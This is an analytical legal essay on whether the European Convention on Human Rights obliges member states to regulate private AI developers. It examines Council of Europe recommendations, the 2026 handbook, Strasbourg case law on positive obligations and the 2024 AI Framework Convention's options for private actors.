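# Positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights as grounds for regulating private AI developers

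## What the argument claims and who makes it

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights (the Court) hears complaints that a state has breached it. The ECHR does not bind ordinary private companies, but the Court has long held that a state can breach it by failing to protect people from harm done by private parties. Several Council of Europe bodies now apply that idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that a state may itself be violating people's rights if it does not adequately regulate the AI companies whose systems harm them.

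Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Each member state must secure the rights in the ECHR to everyone within its jurisdiction.
2. Private conduct can defeat those rights, just as official conduct can.
3. The Court therefore requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent private harm and to give its victims a remedy.
4. Private AI systems can cause harm of this kind.
5. So states must regulate the companies behind those systems: the developers who build them and the deployers who put them to use.

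Few people would dispute the first two steps, but the word "regulate" is ambiguous. On the weaker reading, a state need only have some effective legal protection against serious AI harms, which could be ordinary civil liability, data protection law or an existing regulator with enough staff. On the stronger reading, the state must pass binding rules aimed at AI developers.

The weak form needs premise 3 only as stated, and one serious harm is enough to satisfy premise 4. The strong form needs premise 3 to specify the means of protection as well as the result, and premise 4 to concern harms that general law cannot deal with unless it applies to the developer.

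Suppose a letting agency screens tenants with software that marks down foreign surnames. If a rejected applicant can sue the agency under discrimination law and win, the weak form is satisfied, even though no rule applies to the firm that wrote the software. But she may never learn that software rejected her. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials, notes that opaque systems and long supply chains can keep people from spotting a violation or finding out who is responsible. It also restates the Court's long-standing principle that rights must be practical and effective rather than theoretical. Together, these points provide a route from the weak form to the strong one, but only where the general law fails, which someone has to show for each kind of harm.

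### Who owes what to whom

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, and the ECHR is separate from the EU's AI Act. The Council's members include all 27 EU states as well as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and others. The EU is trying to become a party to the ECHR, but until it does, a complaint in Strasbourg has to name a Council of Europe member state. The *Meeting Report* (2025) from the Council's human rights committee records that the European Commission had recently asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a revised draft accession agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. The EU's representative expected the proceedings to take around 18 months, which suggests an answer in 2027.

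No one can bring a complaint against a company before the European Court of Human Rights. Someone harmed by a private AI system must first exhaust the remedies in her own country, where she may well be able to sue the company under national law. If those remedies fail, she can complain to the Court that the state did not protect her. She must also have victim status, meaning that the alleged breach affected her.

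Companies, however, can bring complaints themselves. The Council of Europe handbook notes that legal persons have access to the Court and that the ECHR may protect a business's freedom of expression and its property, including intellectual property. An AI developer could therefore challenge a regulation in Strasbourg, although nobody could bring a complaint against the developer there. A state that regulates AI has to weigh the rights of developers as well as those of the people AI affects.

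Lawyers divide a state's duties under the ECHR into two kinds. A negative obligation is a duty not to interfere with a right, and it is at issue when the police run facial recognition on a crowd of protesters. A positive obligation is a duty to protect a right, including against private parties. If a private firm sells a face-search tool to stalkers, the question is whether the state did enough to stop it. If a company belongs to the state or acts as its agent, the state may be responsible for the company's conduct as its own, so the negative obligation can apply to that conduct too.

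Positive obligations include a regulatory duty and an operational duty. Under the regulatory duty, a state must have laws, supervision and enforcement that protect people in general from a dangerous activity. Under the operational duty, it must take practical steps to protect identified people when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to them, as when the police hear that a man has threatened to kill his former wife. The argument about AI developers relies mainly on the regulatory duty, since nobody can identify a model's victims before its release. States have some choice in how they meet their duties, which the Court calls the margin of appreciation.

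Four rights come up most readily, and invented examples show how a private system might engage each:

- Life (Article 2): triage software in a private clinic ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, and the patient dies waiting.
- Private life (Article 8): a chatbot reproduces a stranger's medical history from its training data.
- Expression (Article 10): a platform's automated moderation deletes a journalist's lawful reports.
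- Non-discrimination (Article 14): the same moderation software deletes posts in a minority dialect far more often than others.

The last example relies on the one before it because Article 14 forbids discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other ECHR rights, so a complainant has to tie a discrimination claim to one of them. A separate protocol bans discrimination generally, but only for the states that have accepted it. The problem of proof is also worst for discrimination. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

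### The two recommendations

The general texts behind the argument come mostly from the Committee of Ministers, where the member states' governments are represented. The Committee issues recommendations to those governments. These are not binding, according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*, although the Committee may ask governments what they have done about them.

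The older of the two relevant recommendations, CM/Rec(2016)3, dates from 2 March 2016 and covers business in general. The Council of Europe's *Human rights and business* (2016) gives its text. In paragraph 15 the Committee set out what a state's positive obligations towards people harmed by business consist of:

- preventing violations where the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real risk;
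- holding an independent, impartial, adequate and prompt official investigation when someone alleges a violation;
- prosecuting effectively;
- setting up accessible and effective mechanisms through which victims get prompt and adequate reparation.

Three of the four duties concern what happens after the harm, and the fourth, a duty to prevent harm, depends on what the authorities knew. None is a duty to write rules for an industry, so the list on its own supports the weak form of the argument.

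The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation CM/Rec(2016)3* (2016), which ties the list to the Court's case law, also supports the strong form. According to the memorandum, the Court puts special emphasis, for dangerous activities, on regulations geared to the activity's special features, particularly the level of risk to life. If AI development counts as a dangerous activity, that comes close to requiring AI-specific rules. The memorandum is less helpful on the preventive duty, because it refers to a "real and immediate" risk where the recommendation says only "real". The word "immediate" matters because much of the harm people fear from AI is spread thinly over many users or is some years away.

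The 2016 recommendation also covers companies, but only through measures for states to take, because the Committee has no power to address recommendations to private bodies. States should take the measures necessary to require companies operating on their territory to respect human rights. They should also "encourage or, where appropriate, require" human rights due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for its effects on people's rights.

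The Council of Europe memorandum suggests that a requirement is appropriate in sectors with particular human rights risks and for activities that can severely affect rights. A government could place advanced AI in either category, or decline to. For a company based outside Europe, any requirement should cover only its activities in the member state concerned. This limit matters because many of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese.

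According to the memorandum, the recommendation is not legally binding, and states have duties only so far as they have ratified the treaties it draws on. All 46 states have ratified the ECHR, so they are bound by what the Court has required of them, but the recommendation cannot add to those requirements.

Four years later, the Committee addressed algorithms in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, adopted on 8 April 2020. Of the texts that governments themselves adopted, this one comes closest to the strong form. In the preamble, the Committee recalls an "obligation" on states to establish legislative, regulatory and supervisory frameworks that prevent, detect, prohibit and remedy human rights violations, whether public or private actors cause them. By using the word "recalls", the Committee presents the duty as one that states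 already have, but it names no judgment that created it.

The operative part asks states to use such frameworks to make sure that private actors who design, develop and deploy algorithmic systems comply with the law and respect human rights. The guidelines in the appendix go into more detail:

- States should make human rights impact assessments mandatory for every algorithmic system that carries high risks to those rights, and should submit the assessments to independent expert review.
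- "High risk" covers uses that can have serious consequences for individuals, and situations where a lack of alternatives makes an infringement especially probable.
- States should take a precautionary approach and require the refusal of certain systems, either because deployment brings a high risk of irreversible damage or because opacity makes human control impractical.

A government that did all this would have satisfied the strong form. But the Committee uses "should" nearly throughout. It placed the guideline on mandatory impact assessments under a heading that begins "Obligations of States", but the obligation to regulate that its preamble traces to the ECHR is a general one to have frameworks, with no mention of impact assessments. The Committee's list of affected rights includes privacy, expression and equal treatment but leaves out the right to life, although according to the 2016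 memorandum, the Court's strongest language on dangerous private activities is in cases about deaths.

Other Council of Europe bodies have taken a similar position. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* summarises ten steps that the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights recommended to national authorities, including impact assessments, human rights standards for the private sector and independent oversight.

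In December 2020 an expert committee went further, adopting a study on whether AI needed its own legal framework. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a primer on that study, reports the study's conclusion that existing rules were inadequate and a new framework was needed. The work eventually led to the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty.

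Both sides can use this finding. A sceptic can ask why anyone needed a new instrument if the ECHR already obliged states to regulate AI developers. A supporter can reply that a state may have a duty it has not yet fulfilled, and that a state with a duty to regulate has to fill gaps in the rules. The reply seems sound if states have that duty, but the sceptic wants proof that they do.

### The handbook on human rights and AI

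The most explicit statement of the strong form is in the handbook already mentioned, the work of the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), a committee of government representatives. The handbook is the most recent of the three texts and has the lowest legal status. According to the Council of Europe meeting report, the CDDH went through the draft paragraph by paragraph and adopted it at its meeting of 24–27 November 2025. It then sent the handbook to the Committee of Ministers "for information", so the ministers were not asked to approve it. The printed edition appeared in April 2026.

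Paragraph 65 of the Council of Europe handbook states that countries have an obligation to protect people against violations by third parties, including commercial enterprises. It lists the means as "mandatory human rights due diligence obligations", effective regulations, and oversight mechanisms throughout the AI lifecycle. The handbook's lifecycle starts with planning and design and includes model building and testing, all before deployment. The paragraph therefore covers developers as well as deployers and prescribes means as well as results, which makes it useful support for the strong form of the argument.

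The sentence has no footnote and cites no judgment, although the document footnotes almost everything. The sentence before it does cite judgments, but they all concern industrial pollution and support a much more modest point, about whether the authorities could reasonably have been expected to act and whether they took the necessary steps.

Twenty paragraphs later, the CDDH discusses due diligence again and uses the 2016 formula, under which states should encourage it or, where appropriate, require it. This discretion is hard to reconcile with an obligation to impose due diligence, and the handbook does not explain how the two fit together.

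According to the same chapter, states generally have a wide margin of appreciation in deciding how to meet their duties over business activities. The margin narrows when a particularly intimate part of private life is at stake and as the threat to the right becomes more serious. The CDDH adds that it "could be significantly limited" where AI systems pose serious risks to human rights. This account probably describes the law better than paragraph 65 does. Under it, states ordinarily choose how to meet their duties, and the strong form of the argument applies, if at all, only to the gravest risks.

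Paragraph 65 still carries some weight because government representatives examined the text paragraph by paragraph and let it stand, which makes it awkward for their governments to call the idea absurd. But the CDDH wrote the handbook as a practical tool for officials, expressly without predicting how future cases will be decided, and acknowledged in it that the Court "has yet to directly address AI". The handbook refers readers to the Court's judgments for the content of a state's duty to protect people against abuses by business, and any authority for paragraph 65 would have to come from those judgments.

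## How the Court's judgments create a duty to regulate private companies

No article of the ECHR mentions companies, and very few spell out a duty to act, so the duty to protect people from harm by private parties comes mostly from the Court's judgments. *Positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Akandji-Kombe, 2007), a Council of Europe guide for lawyers, traces positive obligations to a 1968 judgment about the language of schooling in Belgium. The Court has since extended them to nearly every right in the ECHR, often by reading the article that protects the right together with Article 1, which contains the general duty to secure ECHR rights.

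The Court developed the duty to regulate private companies case by case, so anyone who wants to apply it to AI developers has to argue from the facts of earlier cases. The argument depends on who caused the harm in those cases and how much choice the Court left the state about the remedy. A case that a state lost because its protection failed is enough for the weak form of the argument, but the strong form requires a case that a state lost because it lacked a particular kind of rule.

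### A gap in the criminal law

*X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985) concerned harm done by a private individual. Y, a girl with a mental disability, lived in a privately run home for children. The day after her sixteenth birthday, the director's son-in-law forced her to have sex with him. Dutch law required a victim of that age to make the criminal complaint herself, which Y could not do. Her father complained on her behalf, but a Dutch appeal court held that the law did not let him stand in for her, and nobody prosecuted the man.

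The Court held unanimously that the Netherlands had violated Y's right to private life under Article 8. It held that a state's duties under that article can include measures to protect private life in dealings between individuals. The Dutch government argued that Y could have sued for damages. The Court accepted that states normally choose their own means, but it found civil law insufficient for a wrong of this kind and held that only criminal law could deter it. The Court thus prescribed the type of law a state must have against one grave harm, which supports the strong form. But the missing rule was a general one, unrelated to regulating an industry.

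The Court sometimes imposes only the weak form of the duty. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had tried to secretly film his 14-year-old stepdaughter naked, when Swedish law did not prohibit filming people without their consent. According to the Court's *Factsheet* on the protection of minors, Sweden lost because its law had given her no adequate protection through either a criminal or a civil remedy. Either kind of remedy would apparently have been enough.

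### Pollution and noise from private industry

The Court first applied this reasoning to industry in cases about pollution. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a private company opened a tannery waste treatment plant twelve metres from the applicant's home without the licence that Spanish law required. The plant stood on municipal land and had a state subsidy. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because the authorities had given too much weight to the town's economic interest in the plant and too little to the applicant's home and private life.

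*Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) concerned a chemical factory about a kilometre from the town of Manfredonia. An accident there in 1976 had put some 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. Forty local women complained that the authorities had never told them about the risks or what to do in an emergency. The Court held that Italy had violated Article 8 by failing to give them the information they needed to judge the danger of staying. It did not find that Italy had caused the pollution.

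In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), the pollution came from one of the country's largest steel plants, which had been privately owned since 1993. The applicant lived about 450 metres away, inside a buffer zone where Russian law did not provide for housing. The Court's *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026), a summary of the case law by the Court's registry, describes the state's duty in that case as a duty to have environmental standards and put them into effect. Russia lost because it had neither helped the applicant to move nor effectively reduced the pollution.

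These three judgments establish that a state can be held responsible for a company's conduct. They are weaker evidence that a state must write new rules, because Spain and Russia already had relevant rules and had failed to apply them. A claimant in an AI case could use them most directly against a government that passes an AI law but gives the regulator no staff to enforce it.

In *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, a chapter of the Council of Europe's handbook, the CDDH cites a different case, *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), for the principle that states may be accountable when they fail to regulate private industry properly. The Court stated that principle in *Hatton*, but the applicants lost on Article 8. They lived near Heathrow and complained that a 1993 scheme for night flights let airlines disrupt their sleep. A seven-judge Chamber found in their favour,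 but the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, reversed that finding by twelve votes to five.

The British government had restricted and monitored night noise, commissioned research, and weighed the residents' sleep against the economic value of the flights. The Grand Chamber found that it had stayed within its margin of appreciation. The United Kingdom lost only on Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, because the English courts at the time could not properly examine whether the noise was a justified limit on the residents' rights.

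*Hatton* is therefore a problem for the strong form of the argument. A government that had studied AI and chosen light regulation would cite it in its defence, and would probably have a good case unless the harm were much more serious than the sleep disturbance in *Hatton*.

### Dangerous activities and the two duties

The Court has been far more specific about activities that can kill. Its main statement on these is in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul on 28 April 1993. The explosion buried slum houses and killed 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger almost two years earlier.

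Turkey argued that it had no duty to take preventive measures without an immediate danger, and that on a broad reading of Article 2, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation. The Grand Chamber rejected Turkey's narrow reading and found that it had breached the right to life by failing to prevent the deaths and by failing to respond to them properly.

According to the Court, the regulations for a dangerous activity must:

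- govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision;
- compel everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people whose lives the activity might endanger;
- provide procedures for finding shortcomings in the technical process and errors by those responsible at different levels.

The Court also particularly emphasised the public's right to information. Of all the judgments, this one best supports the strong form, because the Court described what the rules must contain and whom they must bind. Drafters of a law on advanced AI could turn the Court's list into a licence for certain systems, security requirements, inspections and a duty to report faults.

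There are two difficulties. The first is that the authorities themselves controlled the tip, so although the Court held that the duty covers "any activity, whether public or not" in which life may be at stake, it did not need the words "or not" to decide the case. The second is that the list applies to dangerous activities, and the Court's example was industrial activity that is dangerous by its very nature. Software that controls a chemical plant might qualify fairly easily, but a general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because most of its uses endanger nobody.

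The Court also required an official investigation capable of leading to criminal penalties, partly because public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to explain such an accident. In an accident involving a commercial AI system, the developer would usually have that knowledge. A supporter of regulation could argue that investigators therefore need a legal power to obtain the developer's records, although the Court has not said so.

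The list applies to the regulatory duty. The operational duty comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher had become obsessed with a pupil, and the school and the police knew of a series of worrying incidents. In 1988 the teacher shot and wounded the boy and killed his father.

The Court set the test of a real and immediate risk in this case, which concerned a third party's criminal acts. It required the authorities to take only reasonable steps within their powers, and said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The family lost on Article 2 because the Court found that the police never had enough reason to know that the family's lives were at such a risk.

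The two duties require different evidence. Under the regulatory duty, a claimant points to a defect in the general system and need not show that anyone could have identified the victim beforehand. Under the operational duty, the claimant has to show what the authorities knew about a particular danger to particular people. Suppose a mother tells the police that a chatbot is coaching her son to kill himself, and they ignore her. Her complaint about the police would fall under the operational duty. A complaint that the state had no safety rules for such chatbots would fall under the regulatory duty, even if the authorities had never heard of her son.

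### Trade secrets, anonymity and monitoring at work

*Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) is a closer parallel to the technology business because it involved companies that kept safety information to themselves. The applicants had worked as divers for private companies in the North Sea oil industry and suffered lasting damage to their health. Each company used its own decompression tables, which set how slowly a diver must return to normal pressure. Companies treated the tables as business secrets, and a faster table could give its owner a commercial advantage.

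The Court found no breach of the right to life, but it found a breach of Article 8 because Norway had not ensured that the divers received essential information about the risks. According to the Council of Europe chapter, the right to information is a preventive measure and covers risks that have not yet materialised. The judgment is a promising authority for requiring AI developers to disclose their safety test results. It supports the strong form on one point, disclosure, where the comparison is quite close. However, the divers were a small group doing plainly hazardous work under state supervision, unlike most people who use AI.

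*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) concerned an advertisement that somebody placed on a dating site in 1999 in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It said he was looking for an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. The internet provider refused to reveal who had posted it, and the Finnish courts found that they had no power to compel it to.

Finland argued that the boy could have sought damages from the provider. The Court held that this was not enough, because the victim needed a remedy that could identify the actual offender and bring him to justice. It said the legislature had to reconcile the confidentiality of internet services with that need. The Court noted that people already knew in 1999 that criminals could exploit anonymity online, so Finland could not claim the problem was unforeseeable.

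The state lost in this case because it had no rule for a digital service that could bind a private intermediary. A similar claim about AI might arise if a company refused to say which user had made a fake sexual image of a child. But the Court required only a way to identify and prosecute the wrongdoer. It did not require the site to prevent such advertisements, which is closer to what people usually want from AI developers.

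In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company dismissed an engineer after monitoring his messages at work, including private ones to his fiancée and brother. The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8 by eleven votes to six. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used less intrusive means. The Court gave states a wide margin in deciding whether to pass a law on workplace monitoring, since judges could protect employees by applying general law, as long as they examined questions such as these.

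The result differs when the employer is part of the state. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a public college monitored an employee's email and telephone use, and the absence of legal rules on monitoring was enough by itself for the Court to find a violation. A public body needs a legal basis to interfere with private life, but a private company does not, so the lack of a specific law is weaker evidence of a violation by the state when the employer is private. For AI that monitors employees in private firms, *Bărbulescu* therefore points to the weak form of the duty, and I would not expect a claimant to secure a monitoring statute by relying on it.

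### Toxic waste and scientific uncertainty

A Chamber of the Court decided the most recent case in the line, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, on 30 January 2025. For decades people had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in Campania, mostly on private land. Organised criminal groups did much of it, but so did ordinary businesses and individuals. According to the Court's legal summary, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the affected area covers 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants.

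Italy argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness. The Court did not require that proof. The applicants had lived for a considerable time in places that the Italian authorities had listed as affected, and the danger there was serious, genuine and ascertainable. In 1996, a parliamentary inquiry reported rising cancer rates. Studies in 2004 and 2005 raised credible concerns without showing a definite link, and in 2011 the US Navy issued precautionary measures for its personnel in the area.

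The Court held that uncertainty about the exact health effects could not cancel the state's duty, because investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could neglect to investigate and then rely on the resulting ignorance. That reasoning would suit a technology whose effects nobody has measured well. However, the Court applied it to a general risk that the authorities had long known about, and it still required a "real and imminent" risk to life. The judgment therefore does not support claims about a purely hypothetical danger.

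The Court found that Italy had violated Article 2. Italy should have assessed the contamination and managed the risks it found, studied the effects on health, acted against the dumping and given residents timely information. The Court left the choice of practical measures largely to the authorities but examined whether they had acted diligently and in time. According to the Court's summary, it found the legislative response before 2015 slow and piecemeal. Italy did not enact specific serious offences against the trafficking and illegal dumping of waste until that year. In its notice of the ruling, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the Court said Italy should now draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

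*Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (Heri, 2025), a commentary for the legal blog Strasbourg Observers, highlights that the Court focused on the right to life and addressed purely private activities. The second point partly fills the gap that *Öneryildiz* left, since this time the state did not run the dangerous activity. A sceptic can still answer that the dumping was already illegal, so Italy mostly failed to investigate and enforce the law. By contrast, AI developers generally operate openly and within the law.

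### How far the cases carry over to AI

In most of these cases the authorities knew of a hazard, could identify the activity behind it and could tell roughly who was at risk. The people at risk were easier to identify in the industrial cases because they lived near the plant, the airport or the tip. Even in *Cannavacciuolo*, which involved many sources of pollution, the Court relied on the official list of municipalities. It rejected the complaints of nine applicants because they or their relatives had lived outside the listed municipalities, although some argued that listed municipalities surrounded their towns.

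Some uses of AI fit this pattern well. If a clinic's triage software keeps missing heart attacks, there is one deployer, a known fault and an identifiable group of patients. A general-purpose model fits much less well. Its developer may be on another continent, thousands of companies may have built products on it, and the people it harms may have nothing in common except that someone used the model on them. The analogy weakens as a claim moves back from the deployer to the developer, but the strong form of the argument depends on reaching the developer.

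In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), a private company had refused to broadcast an animal-welfare group's advertisement. The Court held that it was neither desirable nor necessary to develop a general theory of how far ECHR guarantees extend to relations between private parties, but it still ruled for the group under Article 10. The Court can therefore apply the Convention to a new kind of private harm without a general theory, but a claimant cannot simply assert that every serious private harm requires a new regulation.

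### The missing judgment on private AI

The Court has dealt with advanced technology mainly when the state was using it. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Court found that the United Kingdom had violated Article 8 because the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted. The Court remarked that any state claiming a "pioneer role" in developing new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

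The registry opens the Court's *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024), a survey of case law relevant to AI, with that remark. The CDDH repeats it in the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, another chapter of the handbook. A claimant could quote it against a government that claims to lead the world in AI. But the Court was talking about a state's own use of forensic technology, so the remark cannot establish a duty to regulate companies.

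*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the obvious case to cite on facial recognition, has the same limitation because it concerned a negative obligation. The police apparently used facial recognition to identify a man who had staged a solo protest in the Moscow metro, and then to find and arrest him. The Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no judgment on a state's failure to regulate a private AI company. Judge Saadet Yüksel said in January 2025 that the Court had not yet heard a case directly related to AI and human rights, though she thought one was likely to come (*Dialogue between judges 2025*, 2025). The Court's guide of February 2026 has sections on pollution, online platforms and the surveillance of employees, but none on AI. AI did come up at the Court in another way in 2026. The Court's notice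 *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants before the Court* (2026) records that the lawyer had relied on unverified AI-generated citations.

It is less clear whether a suitable case is pending. At the January 2025 seminar, the Court's then president, Marko Bošnjak, mentioned pending applications on emerging technologies but did not say that any concerned a private AI company. Other applications may be pending that outsiders cannot see, because the Court normally publishes the details of an application only once it has asked the government to respond.

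## What the 2024 AI treaty requires for private companies

Since the Court has not yet ruled on a private AI company, the obvious place to look for an express duty is the Council of Europe's own treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI treaty). The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature that September, but it is not yet in force. Its parties, the states and organisations that ratify it, must deal with the risks that private companies create, but they may choose how and do not necessarily need a new law. The AI treaty therefore supports the weak form of the argument much better than the strong form.

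### The two options in Article 3

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors.

If a software company runs a fraud-detection system for a city's welfare office under contract, subparagraph (a) covers that work, so the whole treaty applies. If the company sells the same system to an insurer, subparagraph (b) applies instead, as it does to most commercial AI.

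Each party has two options for meeting its duty under (b), and must announce its choice in a declaration:

- It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- It can take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

Most of the treaty's substance is in Chapters II to VI, which cover the protection of human rights and democratic processes, principles such as transparency and accountability, remedies for victims, and risk management. Article 16, for example, requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with documentation and, where appropriate, testing. A party that takes the second option does not have to apply these provisions to ordinary companies, but its measures must still fit the treaty's purpose.

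The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report (2024), a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation of it, explains the second option. According to paragraph 29, a party must adopt or maintain appropriate measures to address a risk, not merely acknowledge it. These measures can be administrative or voluntary and need not include additional legislation. A government could apparently rely, at least in part, on a code of conduct that AI companies had agreed among themselves.

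A party could take the first option, applying Chapters II to VI to companies, without passing any binding rules aimed at AI developers, provided that its existing measures were sufficient. Many of the treaty's obligations are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and according to the Council of Europe report, the drafters chose those words so that existing law could be enough. Parties may rely on general laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, and even on guidance that is not legally binding.

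Academic commentators have noted that the two options are hard to tell apart. They have also argued that under either one, subparagraph (b) imposes a positive obligation to regulate private actors, including by preventing harm in advance. That seems right, because the duty is binding and concerns private conduct. But if a party can sometimes fulfil it with voluntary measures, "regulate" means little more here than in the weak form of the argument.

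### Why the ECHR still applies

According to paragraph 13 of the Council of Europe report, no provision of the AI treaty is intended to create new human rights obligations. The treaty's binding obligations are meant to help parties carry out the human rights duties they already have. A claimant therefore cannot use the treaty to fill the gap in the Court's case law if the ECHR does not already require rules for AI developers.

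A government cannot use the AI treaty to reduce its ECHR duties. Under paragraph 29, whichever option a party chooses for carrying out its duty over private actors, it may not derogate from its international human rights obligations or limit their application. For a Council of Europe member state, those obligations include the ECHR as the Court interprets it.

A member state might take the second option and rely on a voluntary code. If a company ignored the code, its chatbot revealed a woman's medical history to strangers, and the national courts could offer her no remedy, she could complain to the Court under Article 8. The government could not defend itself by citing the AI treaty, which permits voluntary measures only where they leave existing duties intact. The Court would ask whether national law had protected her private life effectively, just as it would if the state had taken the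 first option or never signed the treaty.

For a country outside the Council of Europe, the same clause preserves its obligations under the human rights treaties it has joined. Canada and Japan have signed the AI treaty, but the ECHR does not bind them, so the clause gives their residents no way to bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights.

The AI treaty could still influence the Court indirectly. Its principles on transparency and oversight deal with AI far more specifically than the ECHR does. Judges might draw on them when deciding what effective protection requires, although they would still be interpreting the ECHR.

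### How the drafters dropped direct coverage of companies

The Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study, which concluded that existing rules on AI were inadequate, considered two kinds of treaty. An ordinary convention would have contained concrete duties and individual rights, while a framework convention would set out broad principles and leave states to work out the details. The study identified three advantages of a framework convention: it would avoid detailed rules that might be premature, attract more states, and better protect innovation from rigid regulation.

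The treaty's first drafts, the "Zero Draft" of June 2022 and its revision of February 2023, applied directly to both public and private actors. They defined an "AI provider" and an "AI user", which gave the drafters a way to address companies. They also gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. In July 2023 the negotiators published a new draft without the definitions, the direct coverage of private actors or the specific rights.

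Negotiators still had to settle how far states would have to apply the treaty to companies. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir's (2024) report for PACE's legal affairs committee, describes the final months. A draft from December 2023 still included an "Option A" that did not exclude private actors from the treaty's scope. Some states would not accept it, so other options set looser duties for the private sector. Shortly before the last meeting, negotiators proposed clauses that would have let a state opt out of covering companies. The drafting group, which admitted only potential parties, then agreed on the present system so late that the full committee had no time for meaningful debate.

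The negotiators kept their positions confidential, so outsiders cannot be certain which states resisted. Campaigners evidently suspected the United States. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, they suggested that if the United States was worried about its own law, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

The treaty's negotiating history is poor evidence of what the 46 member states of the Council of Europe owe under the ECHR. The negotiators gave up a text that covered companies directly, which could suggest that their governments did not believe they were already obliged to regulate those companies. But the final text was a compromise with eleven states from outside the Council of Europe. In 2020, the Committee of Ministers, on which only member states sit, had recalled an obligation to have frameworks that covered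 private actors too.

### The objection and the case for flexibility

On 13 March 2024, the day before the final negotiating session ended, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights issued a statement, which Ævarsdóttir reproduces, asking for the treaty to include a positive obligation to create "a legal and regulatory framework that effectively protects individuals" from violations by public or private actors. The negotiators did not include it.

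The following month, PACE's legal affairs committee objected in paragraph 7 of its draft opinion for the Assembly that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. It considered the system of declarations bad for legal certainty and called the different approach to companies "a significant loophole". It also argued that treating companies differently went against the Court's case law on positive obligations. The committee wanted all member states to choose the first option when they ratified.

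The complaint about legal certainty is well founded, since nobody can know what a party must do about companies without reading its declaration, which the party may amend at any time. The claim that the AI treaty conflicts with the case law is harder to defend, because the Court usually lets states choose how to protect rights, and the treaty expressly preserves whatever the Court does require.

The treaty could conflict with the ECHR where the Court has required a particular kind of law, as it has for sexual abuse and for activities that endanger life. The treaty's phrase "other appropriate measures" might encourage a government to rely on a voluntary code against such dangers, which would probably breach the ECHR.

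Supporters of the compromise can point out that AI risks cross borders and that a treaty needs members with different legal systems. Ævarsdóttir generally accepted this reasoning but disliked the result. She would have settled for an opt-out under strict conditions, with full coverage of companies as the default. Any state excluding companies would then have had to do so openly.

In return for the looser wording, the negotiators added a duty, in Article 24, for each party to report on what it has done, including about private actors, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' own representatives. It can make only non-binding recommendations, so the system depends largely on peer pressure, which Ævarsdóttir hoped would bring progress over time.

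### What the EU and Ukraine have declared

As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's official record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed three declarations about private actors. Norway chose the first option when it signed in 2024, as did the EU when it ratified on 15 May 2026. Ukraine chose the second when it signed on 15 May 2025.

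The EU's declaration is the most detailed. Under it, the EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in its territory. It will do so through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI, and possibly through other EU law.

Unlike the AI treaty, the AI Act directly binds companies that supply or use AI systems. If the strong form of the argument is right, the ECHR requires this kind of law. But the EU passed the Act under its own powers, before it had joined the AI treaty, so the Act's existence does not show that the ECHR requires such a law.

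The AI Act also has gaps. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system used in a listed sensitive area can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm. The list includes software for asylum officials, but a program that only sorts incoming documents might count as performing a "narrow procedural task" and fall outside the high-risk rules.

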